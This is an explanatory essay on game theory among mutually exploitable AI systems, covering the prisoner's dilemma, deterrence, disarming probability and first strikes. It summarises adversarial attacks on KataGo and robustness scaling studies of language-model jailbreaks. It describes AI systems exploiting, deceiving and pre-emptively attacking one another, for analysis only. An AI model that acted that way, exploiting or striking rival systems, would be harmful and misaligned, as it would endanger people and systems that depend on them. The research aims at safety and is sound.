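# Exploitation, deterrence or agreement: long-run outcomes among many AI systems that can exploit one another

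## The three outcomes and the game behind them

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning system performs when an opponent picks the worst inputs for it. A system can do very well on typical inputs and still have weaknesses that an opponent can use. To exploit a system is to use such a weakness to make it act against its own goals or to take its resources. Engineers may one day fix these weaknesses. If they never do, and if there are several powerful AI systems and none can dominate the rest (a multipolar world), each will stay open to attack by the others, however capable it becomes. No such systems exist yet, so how they would treat one another is mostly a question for theory, especially game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

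*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which Adam Gleave wrote for the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI in 2023, names the long-run outcomes that such a world might reach. Developers often train or check a main AI system with the help of other AI systems, such as a model that scores its answers, and Gleave's chief worry is that the main system will learn to fool these helpers. He discusses the long-run outcomes as part of a secondary worry, that an AI system with good intentions could still be too exploitable to hold hostile systems in check.

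Gleave splits the future into three cases, according to whether researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, after it, or never. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) He deliberately sets a low bar, counting the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. He would tolerate bounded losses, such as attackers permanently tricking AI systems into giving them 10% more resources in a trade. He would even tolerate attackers who can divert most of a system's resources for a while, as long as the damage is not permanent and the attackers eventually run out of such tricks.

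Gleave's subjective probabilities are 20% for a solution before transformative AI, 45% for one after it, and 35% for never. These are one group's guesses from 2023, supported by verbal arguments but not by calculation. Because the bar for a solution is so low, the 35% is a stronger claim than it looks. It is the chance that even the most advanced systems will always have weaknesses that an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. Together, the 45% and 35% give an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives while it is still exploitable, so a multipolar world might have to live with the problem for a time even if a solution eventually comes.

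For the case in which no solution ever comes, Gleave names three outcomes:

- **Mutual exploitation.** Systems exploit one another whenever it pays. Gleave's own word is "chaos".
- **Mutual deterrence.** Each party holds back because it expects ruinous retaliation if it attacks. Mutually assured destruction is the extreme case, and Gleave thinks that such a balance would be unstable.
- **A non-exploitation agreement.** Systems explicitly bind themselves not to exploit the other members, perhaps by rewriting themselves so that they provably cannot. Gleave compares this to arms control, and adds that it might be hard to verify that a system had really rewritten itself.

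He also describes a fourth possibility, in which one system gains so large a lead that it can defend itself against all the others. He ranks the four only loosely. One dominant system might be preferable to constant conflict, and the outlook is bad if neither deterrence nor dominance develops.

Gleave covers all of this in a few paragraphs, without a model. He does not assign payoffs to the parties, say which outcome is most likely, or work out what would move the world from one outcome to another. A small, old game supplies much of what is missing.

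### One table

Each of two parties chooses either to restrain itself or to exploit the other, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the party whose moves label the rows, and the second is the payoff to the other party.

| | Other party restrains | Other party exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Exploit** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

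The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured what future AI systems would gain or lose by exploiting one another. Two parties who leave each other alone do well (3 each). A party that exploits a restrained one does even better (5), while its victim gets nothing (0). Two parties who exploit each other get little (1 each).

If the other party restrains itself, the row party gets 5 by exploiting and 3 by restraining itself. If the other party exploits, the row party gets 1 by exploiting and 0 by restraining itself. Exploiting is better for the row party in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for the other party. Both therefore exploit and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get from mutual restraint.

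This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), its discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation who had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row in early 1950. The name comes from Albert Tucker's story about two arrested partners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: exploiting a restrained party, mutual restraint, mutual exploitation, and being the only restrained party. Here the payoffs are 5 > 3 > 1 > 0.

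Mutual exploitation is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies that "counters" itself, meaning that each player's strategy is the best available reply to the others' strategies. He proved that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players can choose their moves at random. He also noted that when one player's gain need not be the other's loss, different equilibria of the same game can give the players different payoffs.

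This definition reveals an ambiguity in Gleave's labels. He uses "equilibrium" for deterrence and for one dominant system, and calls mutual exploitation chaos. In the table, mutual exploitation is the equilibrium. It is unpleasant, but neither party can escape it alone, because the first to stop exploiting drops from 1 to 0.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument requires each party to know only its own payoffs, and nobody has to compare one party's payoffs with the other's. This makes the argument easier to apply to AI systems, whose goals might have no common measure, so a payoff of 3 for one system need not equal a payoff of 3 for another. Taking turns exploiting each other would not help the two parties, since a party that gets 5 one time and 0 the next averages 2.5, which is less than 3.

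The game depends on two assumptions, though. One is that conflict destroys something. Gleave allows that conflict between AI systems might be closer to a transfer of wealth, where one side gains what the other loses. If it were exactly that, no outcome could be better than another for both parties. The 3 and the 1 could not both appear in the table, and the parties would gain nothing by agreeing to hold back.

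The other assumption is that the parties cannot avoid each other. Suppose that each could also walk away, and that doing so gave both of them 2. In games of this type, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, mutual exploitation is no longer an equilibrium, because either party would rather take the 2 than stay with the 1. In the remaining equilibria, the two have no dealings, so they avoid the worst result but never reach the 3. In another context, Gleave mentions a similar practical measure, training an AI system on a network with no outside connection, but notes that this becomes awkward if the system has to interact with the world to learn.

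### Three ways to play it, and the disarming probability

Each of Gleave's three outcomes corresponds to a version of the game. If the parties play the game in the table once, with no later consequences, both exploit. If exploitation leads to retaliation later, restraint can be the better move even for a party that cares only about its own payoff. If each party can bind itself to restraint on condition that the other does too, both are choosing between a payoff of 3 and a payoff of 1.

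The last and most drastic change is to let the players make binding agreements. Game theorists call a game "non-cooperative" when players cannot do this. The prisoner's dilemma is non-cooperative in this sense, so players who can bind themselves are playing a different game. The hard part is explaining how an AI system could gain this ability and how the others could tell that it had.

Retaliation, by contrast, needs no contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash commented on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates until the other defects and punishes from then on. Constant mutual exploitation is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so retaliation makes restraint possible but not certain. Which of the two the parties end up in depends on what each expects of the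 other.

That equilibrium depends on the victim still being there and able to punish the other player after a defection. Two prisoners who meet again can count on this, but two AI systems perhaps cannot, because an exploit that makes the victim act against its own goals might also stop it from retaliating. The disarming probability, π, is the probability that one attack leaves the victim unable to retaliate. If π is 1, the threat of retaliation is empty and the payoffs in the table apply unchanged. If π is 0, the victim can answer every attack. At π = 0.5, the attacker is equally likely to keep its payoff of 5 or to get whatever retaliation leaves it.

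π is not the chance that an attack succeeds. An exploit that steals half of a system's money may do great damage and still leave it perfectly able to strike back, in which case π is low. Nor does π cover attribution, that is, finding out who carried out an attack; a victim with all its weapons intact cannot use them well if it does not know where to aim. And the number that governs a would-be attacker's decision is its own estimate of π, which may be wrong. With π in the game, the sizes of the payoffs start to matter, where the bare prisoner's dilemma needs only their order. How tempting a gamble is depends on how much there is to win and lose.

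### Who the players are

So far "party" has had no specific meaning. Work on AI and conflict involves three kinds of player, often described with the same vocabulary of deterrence and cooperation, but a result about one kind need not hold for another.

Some papers consider an AI system that pursues its own goals. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes how such a system could become a player in a game. In its account, people assign tasks and AI performs them as long as AI is a tool, but the relation turns into a non-cooperative game as AI systems grow more autonomous. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models one such game, in which an AI system can stay peaceful or seize control while the human authorities can trust it or strike first. That game has two equilibria, one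 in which neither side attacks and one in which both do, whereas peace is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Because the AI system's opponent in the model is human, the model leaves open how two such AI systems would deal with each other.

An AI system can also act for an owner, such as a person or a company. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this owner the principal. They stress that it is not enough for every system to serve its principal faithfully, because principals with diverging interests will have agents with diverging interests. Two perfectly obedient systems can therefore be in the game shown in the table above. When interests partly overlap, Hammond and colleagues call an outcome "conflict" if another outcome would be better for at least one party and worse for none. By that definition, mutual exploitation is conflict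 even if it causes no visible damage. One-sided exploitation is not, however much the victim loses, because every other outcome in the table would leave the exploiter worse off.

Most of the recent argument about AI and deterrence concerns states that own AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses "mutually assured AI malfunction", a regime in which states deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage, or as a last resort bomb, a rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites contributions to the debate on this idea from the RAND Corporation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a prisoner's dilemma in which the player is the defence minister of a mid-sized state, negotiating with a rival over limits on autonomous weapons.

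In the state version, states deter the building of an advanced system, whereas Gleave asks what would restrain advanced systems that already exist. The threat to sabotage a data centre also does not depend on AI systems being vulnerable to adversarial inputs, so it would remain even if researchers solved robustness completely. Arguments about whether such sabotage would work are therefore poor evidence about whether AI systems could deter one another.

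π also depends on the kind of player. A state whose AI systems an attacker has disabled still has an army, and Gleave counts conventional military force among the possible replies to a cyberattack. An AI system that acts for itself can respond only with what it controls, which the attacker may have just taken. However, an AI system that rewrites its own code might be able to commit itself more firmly than any government can. If it has an owner, though, the owner may be able to change the code back.

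Gleave switches between all of these players in a few paragraphs. Mainly nation states retaliate in his sketch of deterrence. In his sketch of an agreement, AI systems modify themselves on behalf of "AI systems and their principals".

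## Why very capable systems might stay exploitable

The game in the last section matters only if the parties can exploit each other. If greater capability removed the weaknesses that make exploitation possible, the game would not apply to the most advanced systems. The clearest test so far comes from the board game Go.

### The Go case

Go should be a good game for developing robust AI. Players have a limited set of legal moves, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so a program that learns to win must also learn to withstand an opponent. KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches, looking ahead through possible continuations to correct its neural network's initial evaluation.

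In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by leading it into blunders that a human would avoid. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the decisive loss. An AI system that fell to this kind of exploit would have no warning and little time to protect its ability to retaliate.

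More search helped KataGo, but not enough. At 10 million steps per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. (*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives 76%, but in a sample of 50 that is a difference of two games.)

Gleave co-authored this study and two others discussed below, so much of the evidence for his premise comes from his own group. Other people have checked at least the Go result. KataGo's creator confirmed the weakness, and Go players have since used it by hand to beat several other leading programs.

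The attempts to repair KataGo are better evidence about the long run than its first defeat. An earlier adversary, trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, had beaten KataGo without search in 99.9% of games. Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo to block this adversary, which then lost all 1,000 games of a rematch. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and this was the one that won 97.3% of its games.

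In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. Within months, the adversary's win rate had dropped to almost zero. Wang and colleagues then increased the adversary's training by about half, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new KataGo.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three more serious defences. The first was the one KataGo's developers had already been using for a year, which was to train the system on examples of a certain weakness. A new adversary, trained with 6% of KataGo's compute, exploited a different weakness and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps. The developers then added examples of this weakness to the training, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 search steps.

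Next, the team spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 steps. The rounds had given KataGo some protection, since the same adversary won only 4% at 4,096 steps. But the last adversary of the series, trained with 26% of the defender's compute, won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps.

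Finally, the team built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause. It lost 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

KataGo needed little compute to learn to beat any adversary that had stopped learning, but it kept losing to adversaries that were still learning. In the nine-round race, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in Go, though they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a program fully robust. Their result is discouraging because the weakness is so simple. A novice can avoid it once someone explains it, but KataGo still failed on slight variations after training on a great many examples.

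These results may not carry over directly to AI systems that confront each other in the world. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas a real victim could notice its losses and adapt. The adversary could also query KataGo's network on any position. A system that keeps its network private would deny attackers most of this practice, but perhaps not all of its benefits. The same adversary won 6.1% of games against one other superhuman program and 3.5% against another, without training against either.

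Go programs may also be unusually easy to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains against a copy of itself rarely faces unusual strategies. Other training methods, including one used to train a program that beat professional poker players, might produce more robust systems.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

The Go studies show that AI systems with superhuman skill can still be exploitable, but not whether exploitability shrinks or grows as AI develops. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask the general question in a 2021 book chapter, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* The side with the advantage when both invest little may not have it when both invest a lot. Predicting the trend requires measuring how much each side gains from an extra unit of investment.

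*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models. It used two families of models, with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The defence was adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack their own model and add the attacked inputs, with the correct answers, to its training data.

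Size alone did not reliably protect models. On the spam task, one model was easier to fool than another in its family, despite being more than 50 times as large. Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attackers' success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time while the defender spends more and more on adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, their curves have roughly this form:

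A = k × D^s

Here D is the defender's compute, A is the compute the attacker needs, and k is a constant. The exponent s determines which side gains when both use more compute. If s is 1, a defender who doubles its compute forces the attacker to double too. In all the models studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. If both sides had equal and growing compute budgets, the attacker would eventually have enough to get through, however large the defender's initial lead.

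That race is over one model, but developers keep building larger ones. Howe and colleagues found that k rises with model size, so the same amount of defence compute gives a larger model more protection. Suppose k grows as the model's size to the power b, and the defender's compute grows in proportion to size. The attacker's compute must then grow as size to the power b + s. As models grow, attacking takes more compute relative to defending if b + s is greater than 1, and less if it is smaller than 1. Howe and colleagues do not estimate b, but they say that if their trend continues, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend.

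They also tested defences against attacks that differed from those used in training. Larger models coped better when the difference was modest, but no model of any size held up reliably when it was bigger. The exponent s was also worse for the defender when the attack was new, which resembles what happened to KataGo.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed data published by Howe and colleagues to estimate how the compute needed for defence grows with model size. Canale registered the method and decision rule in advance. On the spam task, the compute needed to reduce the attackers' success rate to 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about four times as much compute for defence, but ten times as much for pretraining, the general training that comes first, because every model in this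 family trained on the same amount of text. From the smallest model to the largest, defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to about 0.03%. This share would have stayed the same with an exponent of 1 and grown without limit with an exponent above 1.

Canale's result need not contradict Howe and colleagues', because Canale gives the attacker the same number of attack steps at every model size. An exponent of 0.60 means that a growing defender can easily stay ahead of an attacker whose effort stays fixed, but rival AI systems would increase their effort.

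The estimate also has weaknesses. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. The smallest went through 60 rounds of training and the largest through 5, so the estimate may overstate the compute needed to defend small models and understate the exponent. After training against a weaker kind of attack, no model reached the 10% target against the stronger kind. Canale's result uses the same data as the original study, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings.

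Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, looked at the attacker's bill directly. They measured how much compute different classes of attack need before they succeed against a language model on half of a set of harmful requests. They compared models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters from the same family:

| Class of attack | Rise in cost from smallest to largest model | Success rate, smallest model | Success rate, largest model |
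|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 20-fold | 99% | 73% |
| Cheap | 2.8-fold | 99% | 94% |

The largest model is 14 times the size of the smallest, so the cost of the expensive class grew roughly as size to the power 1.1, and the cost of the cheap class as size to the power 0.4. (These are the attacker's costs, so a high exponent favours the defender, unlike with Canale's defence costs.) If this continued, a model ten times as large would cost its owner ten times as much to run, but an attack from the cheap class would cost only about two and a half times as much. Attackers who can choose will choose the cheap class, so resistance to expensive attacks is little evidence that a model is safe. These exponents are very rough because each is based on only two models, and all three models are small by current standards.

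Defending against one class of attack can make another more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a model with a version that had received extra safety training. With the extra training, the success rate of the attack that needed fewer resources fell from 86% to 83%, but the success rate of the one that needed more rose from 36% to 67%.

### How expensive an attack has to be

In traditional computer security, the work factor is the effort that a break-in takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders of language models should aim to make attacks too much work for realistic attackers, and need not make them impossible. The payoff table from the previous section shows what making attacks harder would change.

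If an attack reduces the attacker's payoff by c, exploiting a restrained party yields 5 − c, compared with 3 for restraint. Exploiting a party that also exploits yields 1 − c, compared with 0 for restraint.

- If c is less than 1, exploiting is still better whatever the other party does.
- If c is between 1 and 2, exploiting is better only against a party that restrains itself.
- If c is more than 2, restraint is always better, and the parties need neither threats nor treaties.

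AI systems could remain exploitable forever and still leave each other alone, as long as attacks use more resources than they bring in. Mutual exploitation therefore requires both that every system has weaknesses and that exploiting them takes few resources compared with what an attacker can gain. This is harder for a defender to prevent when it controls more, because attackers can justify putting more resources into attacking it. An attacker can also spread the work of developing an exploit over many victims if the same exploit works on all of them.

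None of the experiments measures this comparison, since a lost game of Go or a misclassified email has no defined value in resources or power. The experiments give good reason to expect exploits, but they provide much less evidence about whether those exploits would lead to the catastrophic outcomes Gleave has in mind when he puts the chance of "never solved" at 35%.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attacks succeed far less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. A system with a large lead might therefore be safe from everyone else, but in a multipolar world the leading systems have rivals close to their own level.

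### Parity or a final victory for defence

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives one argument that systems would stay exploitable even when both sides are as capable as they will ever be, and one that they would not.

Very capable systems might always be exploitable because progress in machine learning tends to help both attackers and defenders. Gleave would be surprised if the systems of 2040 fell for the attacks of 2020, but he finds it quite plausible that they would fall for attacks invented in between. He thinks it is natural to start by assuming that the balance between attackers and defenders will stay the same. Human-level intelligence is evidently not enough to prevent exploitation either. People evolved among others who tried to deceive them, and they are good at noticing manipulation, yet some cults have still persuaded their members to give up their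 possessions, their freedom and even their lives.

The history of cryptography suggests that very capable systems might not stay exploitable, because defenders seem to have won after a very long period in which neither side could win for good. People have used ciphers for thousands of years, and for most of that time other people broke them. In the Second World War, the Allies and Germany each read many of the other's messages. The Data Encryption Standard, which dates from 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. The Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, has survived intense scrutiny ever since, and experts still consider it secure in practice.

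This history is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating from failed defences. In 1940, a student of cryptography could have concluded from the consistent record of ciphers being broken that codebreakers would always keep up. That record was far longer than the decade or so of adversarial robustness research available to Gleave.

But cryptography had an advantage that AI may lack. Each additional bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and adds almost no work for the defender. The attacker's work therefore grows exponentially with the defender's, while Howe and colleagues measured growth with an exponent below 1. Cryptographers also had an exactly defined task, to make a message unreadable without the key. A general AI system has to act sensibly on an endless variety of inputs, and nobody has defined "sensibly" exactly. The analogy shows that a long stalemate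 can end, but for AI that depends on finding a technique that multiplies attackers' work in a similar way, and none is known for general systems.

Ordinary software lies somewhere in between. Gleave thinks that most major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would give a remote attacker full control, but most attackers can no longer find one. If AI followed the same pattern, the multipolar problem would remain with fewer players, because the strongest systems would still be vulnerable, but mainly to one another rather than to small actors.

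Competition could slow even this kind of progress if making systems robust worsens their ordinary performance. Gleave calls this loss a "robustness tax". He cites a method that was the best of its kind in 2022 for resisting manipulated images. It classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, a level that unprotected systems had reached four years earlier. A developer in a close race might not accept a four-year delay. But the size of the tax seems to vary widely. In the experiments of Howe and colleagues, performance on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. KataGo was exploitable even though Go has no fundamental conflict between playing well and playing robustly. The tax can therefore explain why some developers would leave their systems vulnerable, but it cannot be the only reason systems are vulnerable.

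### AI-run research and formal proof

Past effort on robustness may be a poor guide to future effort. Gleave expects that once much of the economy depends on vulnerable AI systems, spending to protect them could rival what the world now spends on information security, or even a country's defence budget. AI systems that can do research would also make each result cheaper. Transformative AI might therefore lead to a solution that its makers failed to find before they built it.

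But attackers would have the same researchers, and more valuable targets. Whether defenders gain more depends mostly on whether a lasting solution exists. If some technique is hard to discover but nearly impossible to break afterwards, as seems to be true of modern ciphers, more research on both sides would lead to its discovery sooner, and the contest would then end. If no such technique exists, more research would only make both sides find new attacks and defences faster. The Go experiments suggest one way automated research could help defenders. Most of their work is finding attacks before an opponent does, and automation could make this much easier. However, a defender would still have to find every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one.

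Unlike testing, a formal proof that a program meets a specification covers every input the specification allows, including inputs that no attacker has thought of yet. Such certainty is already possible for narrow enough tasks. For example, a program can play noughts and crosses in a way that no opponent can exploit. In principle the same calculation would yield an unbeatable Go program, but Go has around 10^172 possible positions, and no computer could go through them all.

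For neural networks, the guarantees available when Gleave wrote were much more limited. In early 2023, one of the best methods could classify 77.8% of test images correctly and prove that no change below a certain tiny size would alter the answer. When the permitted change was three times as large, but still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%. Neither guarantee covers other kinds of change, such as rotating the image.

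Proofs may do more for the conventional software around an AI system, such as the code that stores its data or controls who may send it commands. If developers could verify all of that code, they would prevent a large class of break-ins. This would lower the disarming probability, π, because a victim whose weapons and backups run on verified software is harder to disable in a single attack. Verifying this code would not protect the AI system's own judgement.

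Deception works on a system's judgement. Suppose one AI system persuades another to hand over resources in return for a promise it never intends to keep. Every program involved may have run exactly as specified. To rule this out by proof, someone would have to define formally what it means to be misled, and the proof would have to cover facts about the outside world that aren't in the code, such as the other party's intentions.

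Learning from experience can reduce the problem. Gleave suggests that a system might not need to resist every trick if it can detect exploitation and adapt, and Tseng and colleagues propose something similar for Go. But opponents can influence what such a system learns, and a patient opponent could deliberately feed it misleading experience.

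## Why systems would exploit one another

A weakness gives other systems the opportunity to exploit it, but they also need a reason. In the payoff table, exploiting gives a higher payoff whatever the other party does, so it would be the better choice for each of two systems that dealt with each other only once. But systems that share an economy or a network will probably meet many times, and how a party behaves now can change how others treat it later.

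### Repeated dealings

Suppose two parties play the game in the table repeatedly, with no known last round. Each values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, the round after that at δ², and so on. A patient party has a δ close to 1. Doubt that the game will continue also lowers δ. For example, a party that does not mind waiting, but sees a 10% chance in every round that the game will stop, has a δ of 0.9. Both parties follow the rule that Nash pointed out to Flood and Dresher, which is to show restraint until the other party exploits, and to exploit from then on.

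A payoff of x in every round is worth x + δx + δ²x + …, which adds up to x/(1 − δ). Permanent restraint is therefore worth 3/(1 − δ). A party that exploits gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. A system that exploits gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so restraint holds if the later rounds together matter at least as much as the present one.

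The figure of 0.5 comes from the illustrative payoffs. If the payoff from mutual exploitation were 2 instead of 1, punishment would hurt less, and δ would have to be at least two thirds. The argument also assumes that there is no known last round. If both parties know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for exploiting in it, so both exploit. Good behaviour in the second-to-last round then brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

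### When an attack can disarm the victim

So far the victim can always hit back. Now suppose that the first attack on an unsuspecting victim disarms it with probability π, and that a disarmed victim yields 5 in every later round. With probability 1 − π the victim is still able to punish, and the attacker gets 1 in every later round. Exploiting is then worth

5 + π × 5δ/(1 − δ) + (1 − π) × δ/(1 − δ)

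Restraint is still worth 3/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ(1 − π), which means that restraint holds only if

δ(1 − π) ≥ 0.5

A party with a δ of 0.6 will restrain itself only if π is below about 0.17. With a δ of 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.44. Because δ is always less than 1, no amount of patience is enough once π reaches 0.5. A more patient party cares more about future punishment, but also more about future income from a helpless victim.

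Parties can hold back at a higher π when a disarmed victim yields less. If it yielded 4 per round instead of 5, very patient parties could hold back up to a π of about 0.67. If it yielded only 3, no more than it yields in peace, they could hold back at any π below 1. The most tempting exploits are therefore those that leave the victim working. A bombed factory produces nothing for the bomber, but an AI system whose goals an attacker has overridden might go on serving the attacker indefinitely.

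### Attacking out of fear

In these calculations a party attacks because it wants the 5. It might also attack because it is afraid of getting the 0.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy also threatened every country with a coast or colonies. AI developers may face a similar dilemma. To find the weaknesses in its own system, a developer has to search for attacks, and some of these may also work on a rival's system, as the Go adversary occasionally did on programs it had never trained against. Jervis thought the dilemma would ease if defensive weapons were clearly different from offensive ones, but a stock of known exploits is both defensive and offensive.

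Systems with no wish to exploit each other can still fear being exploited. Suppose that exploiting a restrained party is worth only 2 to each of two such systems, less than the 3 each gets from mutual restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual restraint is both systems' first choice. But a system that restrains itself still gets 0 if the other exploits it. In a single round with these payoffs, a system should restrain itself only if it puts the chance of being exploited at 50% or less.

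Jervis believes that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, and that international life is less violent than it might be because states are hard to destroy. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does, instead of having to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger as a fragile state does.

The repeated game shows how much this resilience is worth. Let q be the probability, in one party's estimate, that the other will attack in the present round. Assume that a party disarmed by surprise gets 0 from then on, that two simultaneous attacks disarm nobody, and that if this round passes peacefully, later ones will too. Write x for δ(1 − π). After multiplying by 1 − δ as before, restraint is worth 3(1 − q) + xq and attacking is worth (5 − 4x)(1 − q) + q. Restraint is the better choice as long as q is below (4x − 2)/(3x − 1).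 For a party with a δ of 0.9, this gives:

| Disarming probability π | Highest q at which restraint is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.44 | 3% |

A party that nobody can disarm does not need to strike first, even if it is almost sure of an attack. At a π of 0.44, a party would still prefer lasting peace, but it will strike first if it thinks the chance of an attack is just over 3%. Such pre-emption can happen without ill will on either side.

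Jervis distinguishes two advantages that attackers can have. A dollar spent on attack may more than offset a dollar spent on defence, which mainly encourages arms races. Or it may be better to strike first than to be struck, which makes any crisis dangerous. The scaling studies of language models concern the cost of attack relative to defence, while π concerns the advantage of striking first. Attackers can have one advantage without the other, since exploits could be expensive to develop and still disarm the victim almost every time.

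Parties act on what they believe about the advantage of striking first, even if they are wrong. Before the First World War, according to Jervis, both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and win quickly. They learned otherwise only after the war had begun, when they faced trenches and machine guns.

Fear can also escalate because each party knows that the other is making the same calculation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason their way into war like this, starting from small probabilities of attack. In one version of his model, each side can make its warning system more sensitive, which improves its chances of detecting a real attack but also produces more false alarms, each of which may lead it to attack. The other side then has more to fear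 and makes its own system more sensitive too.

Depending on the numbers, the process either settles down or keeps escalating. Schelling (1980) explains in *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* that even if it settles, both sides are less safe than they would have been with less sensitive warning systems. If both are equally likely to attack deliberately, and any agreement has to give them identical warning systems, the best agreement is to have no warning systems.

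AI systems could face a similar problem if they defended themselves by automatically attacking whoever seemed to be attacking them. These defences might have to be very sensitive, because a good exploit can give its victim as little warning as KataGo had.

More players make the problem harder to solve. Schelling compares two rivals to armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building. Both would be safer if they agreed to be slower to shoot, but each also has to guard against burglars. Similarly, two AI systems might trust each other completely and still keep their defences set to respond instantly because of a third.

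### Striking first when other players may be hidden

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) asks whether an agent that has found one rival, but does not know how many others are watching, should strike that rival, collaborate with it, or do neither. The question is best known from the "Dark Forest", a science fiction idea that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. Dam points out that it also arises on open networks of autonomous agents.

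In the model, no agent can be sure that it knows of every other agent. The deciding agent wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. Agents it has not observed may attack it, attack its rival or help it, and their choice may depend on what it does.

In one of Dam's examples, an agent faces a rival that is certain to attack in every step after the first. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it. Its own strike has a 90% chance of destroying the rival, and each attack by the rival has a 99% chance of destroying the agent. Over three steps, the agent can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking first is therefore clearly right if no third agent is present.

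Let w be the probability that some hidden agent intervenes. In the worst case for striking, hidden agents destroy whoever strikes and protect whoever holds back, so striking loses up to 0.9 steps. An agent that knows nothing about the hidden agents can be confident that striking is better only if (1 − w) × 0.72 is at least w × 0.9, which means w is at most about 0.445. Dam proves that this threshold is below one half for every course of action, because the largest loss hidden agents could cause is always greater than the advantage they would wipe out. For the same rival, the threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred.

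The theorem limits the case for striking, but it also limits the case for collaborating or doing nothing, and Dam does not recommend any course of action. It applies to any argument based only on the known rival, including the table of suspicions above. A system with good evidence about how hidden agents behave could still have a sound reason to strike.

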